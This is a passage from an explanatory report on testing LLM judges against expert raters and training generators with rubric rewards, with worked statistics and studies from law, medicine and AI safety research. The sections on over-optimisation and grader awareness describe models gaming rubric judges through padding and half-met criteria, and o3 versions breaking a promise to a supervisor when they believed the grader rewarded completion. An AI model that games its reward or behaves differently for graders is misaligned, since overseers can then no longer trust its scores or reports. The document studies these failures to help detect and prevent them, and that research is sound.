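The first two rows make a fair comparison. The judge's 74% is its agreement with the majority, which is easier to agree with than any one specialist because it is right more often. Comparing that figure with the specialists' 68% therefore makes the judge look better than the experts, but comparing it with 84% makes the judge look much worse, because each specialist's own vote helped to decide the majority.

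In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), a study of automated analysis of production processes, model judges came closer to the average of two experts' ratings than the experts came to each other. The paper calls this a statistical artefact, because an average is smoother than individual ratings. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the judge with individual experts. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs, the judge's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the judge may agree with experts no more often than they agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a judge of literature surveys agreed with experts slightly less than they agreed with each other,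 with an average kappa of 0.646 with each expert, against 0.696 between experts.

The staff should report agreement on whole answers as well as on single rubric items. A judge that marks each of nine items correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all nine right on only 63% of answers. If failing one item is enough to reject a proposal, the whole-answer figure matters more.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), clinicians and four model judges marked the same 50 chatbot answers as appropriate or not. The stricter of two independent clinicians passed 52% of them, and the judges' pass rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The study counted GPT-5.5 as too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and Grok as too lenient ten times and too strict four times. The difference was smaller when the judges were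 compared with the most lenient clinician, so a study with only one clinician could have reached a different conclusion.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators, which is their word for the people who mark the items. For the agency, the steps would be:

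1. Leave out one specialist, A. For each proposal, calculate what share of the remaining specialists gave the same mark as A, and what share gave the same mark as the judge.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as A (ρ_judge) and how often A did at least as well as the judge (ρ_A). A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from A's figure because the judge costs less, and use a t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_A − ε.
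4. Repeat this for every specialist, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Count the specialists the judge matched in step 3. If it matched at least half of them, it passes.

Suppose specialists A, B and C all mark the 50 test proposals. The judge and A give the same mark on 40. On the other ten, B and C both side with A on five, both side with the judge on three, and split on two. The 40 matching marks and the two splits are ties, which count for both the judge and A, so ρ_judge is 45/50, or 0.90, and ρ_A is 47/50, or 0.94. ρ_judge is significantly above 0.74, the threshold with an allowance of 0.2 (p is about 0.004), but not significantly above 0.84, the threshold with an allowance of 0.1 (p is about 0.15).

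The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance, which the researcher picks. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves the most money. These values give judges the most leeway in the fields where mistakes may be most serious. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice should take the consequences of mistakes into account, and an agency spending public money on health could reasonably choose 0.1 or less.

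They tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as irregular borders. The agency should likewise test each rubric item separately, because its judge may be fit to mark budgets but not evidence.

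Ties can let a useless judge pass. In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top score would pass, because it would tie on at least 89% of the items. To fix this, they weight each item by how rare its label is. If 20% of the agency's proposals are good enough to fund, each of those would count four times as much as a bad one, so a judge that rejected everything would gain less from its ties on the bad ones.

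Three of the agency's six specialists read each proposal, so each specialist has marked only about 25 of the 50 test proposals, fewer than the 30 that the t-test needs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three of the original researchers, doesn't require the same people to mark everything. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human marks each, replaces one mark with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the results show that disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. If the specialists' agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement on the panel that includes the judge must be at least 0.56.

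Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, and in 47% when each used the prompting method that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the model. For example, every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness. One dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels to check the test against. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

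Passing the test means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people fell below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement left for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A good judge is also more likely to pass when tested on more items. Of the simulated judges that were better than the people, 88% passed with 100 items and 98% passed with 200. With only 50 proposals and a plain pass/fail mark, the agency might well fail a good judge.

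Both tests require evidence that a judge is nearly as good as a person, so a small sample makes it harder for a judge to pass. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser rule for a dental hygiene tutor, though the researchers haven't yet applied the rule. They would keep a judge if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. A small sample makes a poor judge more likely to pass under this rule, because ten labels are rarely enough to detect a difference.

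Passing the test shows only that a judge can replace one expert on a panel. The agency would lose accuracy if it replaced all three readers of a proposal with a single judge as good as one of them.

### Attorneys and judges on legal research

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested their judge before using it to score 13 models on 413 questions of US law. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in a rubric written by attorneys and its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. To choose a judge, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models mark 341 rubric items, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. They compared each model with the majority of the attorneys:

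| Rater | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Attorneys | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – |

All three judges seem to beat the attorneys, but that depends on how Drozdov and colleagues calculated the last row, which they describe in two ways. In the main text, they describe it as the attorneys' agreement with the majority, without saying whether an attorney's own vote counted towards that majority. In a note to the results, they describe it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The note is probably right, because neither attorney in a pair is the reference, which would explain why the attorneys have no error rates.

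If so, the comparison favours the judges, as in the agency's example of 74% against 68%. If all three attorneys marked every item and pairs agreed 83.4% of the time, the attorneys must have been unanimous on about 75% of items and split two to one on the rest. Each attorney would then match a majority that included their own vote on about 92% of items, which is higher than any of the judges.

Drozdov and colleagues don't report GPT-5.4's average agreement with individual attorneys, which would be the fairest figure. That average must lie between 79% (if all the model's errors were on items where the attorneys were unanimous) and 87.5% (if all were on split items). If the model sided with the minority on a third of the split items, as an average attorney does, the figure would be about 85%. So GPT-5.4 is probably about as good as one attorney at marking single items, and the evidence that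 it is better is weak.

If the 83.4% is agreement with a majority that included each attorney's own vote, the attorneys had an advantage and the judges still scored higher, which would be a much stronger result for the judges. Publishing the individual marks would show whether the majority included those votes.

On whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority 86.7% of the time, just below the attorneys' own 87.9%. With 45 answers, one answer shifts the rate by 2.2 percentage points, so this difference is negligible.

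Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced than those of Gemini, which had a slightly higher kappa. This choice is sensible when failing one criterion fails the whole answer. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 10% of the criteria that the attorneys passed, and Claude about 15%. If those errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would pass 38% of fully correct answers with nine criteria, and Claude 23%. The high agreement on whole answers suggests that the errors cluster in a few answers, but a strict judge would still understate how often models succeed.

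They also report that the judges weren't lenient towards their own companies' models, because each judge agreed with the attorneys least on those models' answers. But low agreement doesn't rule out leniency, since the extra disagreements could have come from the judges passing items that the attorneys failed.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did a similar check using a set of 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law, with 12,337 criteria written by experts. Three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an individual expert on 79.4% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.589. Comparing the judge with individual experts is the right way to measure it, but the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so a kappa of 0.589 could mean that the judge is as good as an expert or clearly worse.

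The judge did better at ranking models, putting 90% of pairs in the same order as the experts did, since many errors on single items cancel out over 50 questions. Three other judges agreed with its order on about 99% of pairs, but they ranked all 18 models in the study, of which four scored below 20% and the rest above 55%. Any competent judge would correctly order a pair with one model from each group. An agency can therefore accept a weaker judge for comparing two generators than for deciding whether to fund a particular proposal.

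### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met. HealthBench compares this grader with physicians using macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight however common each is (*ClinConsensus*, 2026).

F1 for passes is twice the number of items that both raters passed, divided by the total number of passes the two gave. In the agency's original table, the specialists passed 60 proposals, the judge passed 70 and both passed 55, so F1 is 110/130, or 0.85. For fails, it is 50/70, or 0.71. The macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.78. A judge that passed everything would score 0.75 for passes and 0 for fails, for a macro F1 of 0.38.

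Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for the HealthBench grader, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader is therefore near the top of the physicians' range, although an overall score and a range across themes aren't strictly comparable. Physicians disagreed with one another on about 22.5% of cases, which Borgohain and Mariathas argue limits how high any grader can score. They suggest looking at those cases separately.

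A later check in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, was less favourable. It used 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's published physician marks. On these, model graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. The sample is small, and *JHealthBench-L* calls the check indirect. The two results suggest that model graders come close to a physician on this task but don't clearly equal one.

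The Japanese physicians' marks also show how uncertain a single answer's score is. Two physicians marked each case, and they agreed on 75.6% of identically worded items, with a kappa of 0.512. Their scores for whole answers differed by 0.235 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. A grader as good as a physician could therefore score an answer 0.5 when a physician would give it 0.7 or more. Such scores are useful for comparing averages over hundreds of answers but not for deciding whether one patient received good advice.

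### Rare failures and false alarms

A model that rarely objects will agree with people on most items if most items are sound. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a set of paired sentences in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. Most of the pairs were sound, and some models agreed with the majority of people on 94% to 95% of all pairs, more than a panel of five people did. But at finding the faulty pairs, the best model was only as good as one person and worse than a panel of three.

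Suppose the agency screens 10,000 proposals for dangerous medical advice, and ten contain it. The judge catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It is right on 99% of the proposals, but about 100 of its 110 flags are false. A judge that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%. Flags are unreliable here for the same reason that passes are unreliable when good proposals are rare.

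MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that check the tools' answers, each for one kind of failure, such as flattery, factual errors or mishandling a student in crisis. Another judge re-examined 140,000 failures that these judges had reported over six months and disagreed with 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become less accurate.

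The team now runs many of the judges up to five times on the same answer, and these judges flag the answer only if every run fails it. The team also chose the model for each judge separately and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear or pervasive failures count. The old rubric for flattery, for instance, could fail an answer for containing three phrases of praise close together, even when the answer also gave the student specific corrections.

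Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 invented test cases. With 21 judges, that makes about 52,000 verdicts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were true | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False flags as a share of all verdicts | 7.6% | 0.09% |

After the changes, fewer than one verdict in a thousand was a false alarm, but false alarms still made up half of the flags because true failures were about as rare. This is good enough for MagicSchool, since an analyst can read 88 flags. But a system that automatically blocked every flagged answer would block nearly as many good answers as bad ones.

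Thirty of the 43 true flags were for malformed or cut-off answers, some of which an ordinary program might have found. The judges for incomplete answers raised 20 flags, all false. The remaining 18 judges raised 38 flags, of which 13 (34%) were true. Those 18 include all the judges for safety, tone and teaching quality.

The improvement is so large that it must be real, but the exact figures are less certain. Rohlfs and colleagues checked most of the earlier flags with fixed rules and all the later ones by hand, so the two percentages aren't quite comparable. They also tested the final judges on the same cases they had used to tune them, and had no independent expert labels to compare the judges with.

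It is also unclear how many failures the judges miss. The team wrote 570 examples of blatant failures to guard against making the judges too lenient, and the final judges caught all of them. But some judges had as few as 12 examples, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. Milder failures are a bigger concern. If a judge would notice a failure on 80% of runs, requiring five unanimous runs cuts the chance of a flag to 33%. MagicSchool records cases with split verdicts at a lower priority, and its live moderation is a separate system. A hospital that relied on such a judge alone would need a rule other than unanimity.

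The agency can't easily answer this question with a random sample. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, specialists would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It is more practical to measure false alarms by having specialists read every proposal the judge flags, and to measure misses by slipping invented dangerous proposals into the pile. Some of the invented ones should be subtle, since a judge that catches only blatant cases adds little to what a clerk would notice.

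### Whether the rubric captures a good answer

In the legal and medical tests, people and models marked answers against the same rubric. High agreement shows that the judge applies the rubric much as an expert does. It doesn't show that an answer which satisfies the rubric is good. The specialists and the judge can agree on every item and still approve a plan that will fail, such as the one whose three services all relied on the same twelve nurses. Removing items that are hard to mark, as CalibratedRubric does, can raise agreement and make this problem worse.

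Checks on a rubric can introduce their own assumptions. Chen and colleagues tested their legal rubrics on answers from a large, a medium and a small Qwen model, and flagged rubrics whose scores clearly departed from the order of model size or didn't separate good answers from bad. An AI system then helped repair the flagged rubrics, and experts reviewed every change. The test can expose vague criteria, but a small model sometimes gives the better answer, and a rubric that correctly rewards it may look faulty.

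The agency can test its rubric without the judge. Some specialists would give each proposal an overall verdict before seeing the rubric, and others would mark the same proposals item by item. If proposals that do well on the rubric often get poor overall verdicts, the specialists can explain what bothered them, and the staff can add it to the rubric.

Another method is to damage a good answer deliberately. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) does this with medical answers. One model inserts errors into an answer, and a grader scores the original and the damaged version against the same rubric. If the errors don't change the mark on any criterion, both versions get the same score. The agency could take a properly staffed version of the three-service plan and assign all three services to the same twelve nurses. If the specialists give both versions the same marks on the rubric, the rubric needs a new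 item, even if the judge agrees with them closely.

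## Improving the generator with expert judgements

So far, the agency has used the specialists' marks only to choose among its 400 proposals, but the marks can also change what the generator writes. The easiest method is to put the specialists' work in the prompt. Training can change the generator far more, but it takes thousands of judgements. A judge model usually has to supply most of them, so the generator also learns the judge's mistakes.

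### Expert ideas and ratings in the prompt

A seed is an idea from a specialist that the generator develops. A nurse who has run home visits might suggest combining them with blood-pressure checks, and the staff could ask the generator for versions suited to different towns. Seeds are most useful for ideas that the model would almost never produce unprompted. Answers tend to cluster around the seeds, so the staff should vary the seeds between runs and leave some runs without any.

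The staff can also show the generator past proposals with the specialists' marks and reasons. The reasons matter because a bare "fail" doesn't show which feature was at fault. To find out whether the examples help, the agency could generate 50 proposals with them and 50 without, then have specialists mark all 100 without knowing which are which. A test of this size would detect only a large improvement, such as a rise from 20% good to 40%.

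A model can also rewrite the generator's prompt after studying its failures, as in Wahi's system for contract reviews. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts a change and a third grades the draft. A coordinating agent applies the change only if it also passes mechanical checks, which can overrule the grading model. The method still depends on correct labels. In one case, a corrupted label led the system to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt so that the generator's answers would match the label.

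### Training on the candidates that pass

The simplest way to train the generator is to keep the proposals that pass the judge, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat. Suppose each new generator reproduces the mix of good and bad proposals it was trained on. A pass from the agency's judge multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 4.5, so the share of good proposals rises from 20% to 53% after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three.

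That assumes the judge makes new, independent errors in every round. If it repeats the same errors, further rounds help no more than repeated approvals from one judge do, and the share stays at 53%.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training to give models a known bias. They told an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to act on behalf of one party, such as its users or the grader that scores its work, and used a second model to keep only the runs that ended as that party wanted. They then had the model remove any mention of the instruction from its reasoning, and fine-tuned it on the result. The version trained to please the grader used a coding style 81 percentage points more often when it believed that the grader favoured the style and users opposed it than when it believed the reverse. Training on selected answers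 can therefore instil a lasting preference, including one the developer doesn't want.

### A rubric as the reward

Reinforcement learning uses the bad answers as well as the good ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied it to medical and scientific questions that a program can't easily mark:

1. For each question, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
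2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each answer against the criteria, and a program turns the marks into a reward.
4. The training program makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose the agency's rubric has two essential items (reach and evidence), one important item (staffing) and one optional item (a plan for measuring results). A proposal that lacks only the measurement plan earns 2.7/3.0, or 0.90, while one that lacks only evidence earns 2.0/3.0, or 0.67.

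The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Four proposals with rewards of 0.90, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.43 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them.

In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. A separate comparison on HealthBench shows where the gain comes from:

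| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Letting the rubric writer see a reference answer added 3.9 points, and rubrics written by people did no better. The agency's specialists might therefore save time by writing a few model proposals and having a model turn them into rubrics. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the HealthBench results, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. The 7% gain on GPQA Diamond is more reliable evidence because that benchmark has an answer key.

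### Rewarding each step

A single reward for a whole answer applies equally to its good and bad parts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge check every step of 1,000 maths solutions. The judge found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% of the steps were correct in solutions with a wrong final answer.

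Their judge links each rubric item to a step. Recommended steps and unusually good insights earn credit, and known errors lose it. If d is the total credit for step *k*, the advantage for every word in that step is

advantage = (r − μ)/σ + (d − μₖ)/σₖ

The first term depends mainly on whether the final answer is right, and the second compares the step with the same step in other solutions. On six maths tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% accuracy with this method, compared with 69.0% using the method of Gunjal and colleagues. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 75.8%, compared with 73.1%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also reports a study in which mixing answer-key rewards with rubric rewards beat using either alone.

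The step-wise method also reduced the share of solutions that went round in circles, from 48.1% to 26.5% on one competition. Xie and colleagues blame the looping on whole-answer rubric rewards, but the model looped even more often (56.8%) before any training. The whole-answer reward did clearly increase the number of self-correction phrases, from about one per solution to 25.

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by marking 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76, and named the same step 80.7% of the time. Outside experts would have been a stronger test, since people who designed a rubric system probably read its items as the system intends. The paper doesn't report agreement between the two authors, so there is no human baseline. In maths, the answer key provides a separate check on the training. A vaccination proposal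 has no final answer to check, but the agency could still reward its budget and its evidence separately.

### Learning from published research

Published papers can supply some of the expert judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract research goals and rubrics from papers, then trained a generator to write plans for those goals. A frozen copy of the original generator judged the plans using the rubrics, which the generator being trained could not see. At first, plans grew much longer as training went on, so the researchers set a length limit and penalised plans that exceeded it.

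Over 225 hours of evaluation, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. This is better evidence than a rise in the training judge's scores, because the experts did not contribute to the reward. But they were judging plans that nobody had carried out, and Si and colleagues found that such judgements predicted results poorly.

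Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of a rubric. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other, and trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper regardless of which was shown first. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

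A smaller judge trained in the same way then supplied the reward for an idea generator. The generator proposed several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with a judge that had no citation training was still preferred 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on citation training. No experts rated the ideas, and nobody tested them.

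Citations reflect how many researchers used a finished paper, and they are free to collect. An expert rating is one person's judgement of a stated quality, and it can be given before anyone does the work. The two overlap, since the 30-billion-parameter judge also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. But popular topics also attract more citations, and citations can take years to arrive. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the journal's prestige instead, which has its own biases. The agency's nearest equivalent to a citation count would be the number of other agencies that adopted a measure, which would favour cheap and familiar measures.

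### How optimisation spoils a judge

On the original 400 proposals, the agency's judge agrees with the specialists 82% of the time. Suppose the staff train the generator until it writes only the kinds of proposal that the judge passes, in their original proportions. If the judge's errors are consistent, it passes every new proposal, but the specialists accept only 53%. Agreement therefore falls to 53% and kappa to 0, although the judge hasn't changed. Further training could lower agreement further by favouring the proposals that the judge overrates most.

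In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in trained reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that true quality in their study rose, peaked and then fell as training continued, and it found the same pattern with rubrics. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also scored its medical answers with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the gap can't be explained by GPT-4o-mini scoring every answer too high by the same amount.

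Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a training judge's verdicts on individual medical criteria with those of a panel of three stronger models. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Some of the initial 39% may be noise, because an inconsistent judge will pass some new criteria by accident, but noise alone wouldn't explain the rise. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

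The weak judge typically passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. The agency's judge could similarly learn to accept "nurses will visit homes" for an item that asks for both visits and a budget.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After the model was trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it judged without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel consisted of models, so experts might not share its overall preference. But the rubric clearly gave the model an incentive to pad its answers, because about 90% of the weight rewarded including something and only 9% went to avoiding faults.

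### Models that learn what the grader wants

A generator can exploit a judge's errors without representing the judge. Højmark and colleagues tested whether models also act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

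Each copy was then given a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could finish the task by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also agreed more with the grader on neutral questions of coding style on average, although the trend was weak or mixed in some tests.

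The o3 run is old, and the invented documents may have made the grader's preferences unusually prominent. Still, Højmark and colleagues cite a more recent Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words. A vaccination generator with this tendency might write differently for the judge than for the specialists, so a good score from the judge would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

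### Fresh labels and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to have experts label the new generator's answers, retrain the judge on them and continue. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds, with most of the gains in the first three, but a little remained at the end. Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels. However, they used a larger reward model in place of human labellers and a generator with only 410 million parameters, so results might differ with real experts and stronger generators.

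Other remedies need fewer labels or none:

- Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give more weight to the old labelled answers that most resemble what the generator writes now. This improved the final model on summaries and chat, but it can't help with a new kind of answer that the old labels don't cover.
- Yang and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always pays. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method.
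- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.
- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions updating rubrics during training and adding criteria that penalise known faults. It lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that models learn.

Developers can also stop training before quality falls, if they can tell when that will happen. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own scores did not indicate this peak. More simply, the agency could have specialists mark 50 new proposals after each round and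 stop training when the pass rate no longer rises.

### Keeping the range of options wide

A generator trained only to maximise its reward should eventually produce nothing but the top-rated answer. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original chance of answer *y*, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model gives *y* a probability

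π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the model is equally likely to propose school clinics, text reminders and home visits, and the judge scores them 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. With β at 0.1, their probabilities become 40%, 33% and 27%. With β at 0.01, school clinics rise to 87% and home visits fall below 2%. The judge's errors are probably much larger than the 0.02 gaps between these scores, so the agency would lose two good options for no reason. A larger β keeps more options but also limits how much the model can improve.

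In practice, training narrows the range of answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the full rubric came to write answers to a template, while dropping criteria at random preserved more variety late in training. Wolf and colleagues warn that continuing each round from the last trained model can exhaust the variety of its answers, and they found that restarting from the original model was more robust. Neither method widens a range that starts out narrow, as *Artificial Hivemind* found it does in ordinary models.

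The reward could favour variety directly. If ten of sixteen proposals are versions of a text reminder, the training program could give the full reward only to the best of them. Tong and colleagues' tournament doesn't do this, so several versions of a strong idea would all score well. The researchers leave recognising distinctive and diverse ideas to future work.

The agency could also divide the work between two models. The original model would list the options, and the trained one would write each of them up as a full proposal. The staff would then get most of the benefit of training in the details of the proposals, which the specialists' rubric covers most fully, without letting the judge decide which options reach the list.

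## Judging research proposals and philosophical arguments

The vaccination agency can count vaccinations after it funds a measure. People who choose between AI safety projects often can't check their choices even that late, because many of the projects concern the risks of systems that nobody has built yet. Philosophers never get an outcome they can count. Researchers in both fields have still collected expert labels and tested model judges against them.

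### How a model wrote 135 research proposals

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6, which produced them in five stages:

1. The team collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. The model read each one and worked out a question that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. After some additions and cuts, 45 questions remained.
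2. For each question, 20 separate runs wrote four proposals each. The team varied the paper summaries in the prompt to make the runs differ.
3. A judge, also Opus 4.6, kept the best of each four. It graded them in five shuffled orders to reduce the effect of position.
4. A model scored the 20 survivors by how closely each resembled any of the 93 human proposals. An AI agent then picked three per question, looking for high scores and a spread of topics.
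5. The model expanded each proposal and compressed it again to about 250 words, ten times over, and a judge chose the best version.

Stage 4 uses resemblance to human work as a proxy for quality. The generator had seen only two of the human proposals, neither of them on the question at hand, so it couldn't simply copy. Baig and colleagues found that selecting this way improved the proposals but made them less novel. This method would also reject a proposal that was better than all 93 human proposals but unlike any of them. Using published papers as the standard, as IdeaTaste does, has the same limitation.

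In December 2025, the team tried an earlier system in a real selection meeting. They chose two of 40 model-written proposals by hand and submitted them alongside the human ones. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, but nobody noticed that a model had written them.

### Ten researchers rate, discuss and revise

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Nearly half of the scores were 1 or 2, and 14% were 4 or 5.

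The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each person revised their own scores, much as in the IDEA protocol. Because the pairs didn't discuss the question with each other, the team could check one pair's scores against the other's.

A model sorted 129 disagreements from the transcripts by their main cause. About 37% came from misreading, confusing text, unfamiliarity with earlier work or uncertainty about how well a proposal had to answer its question. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of finishing differently.

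This is how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

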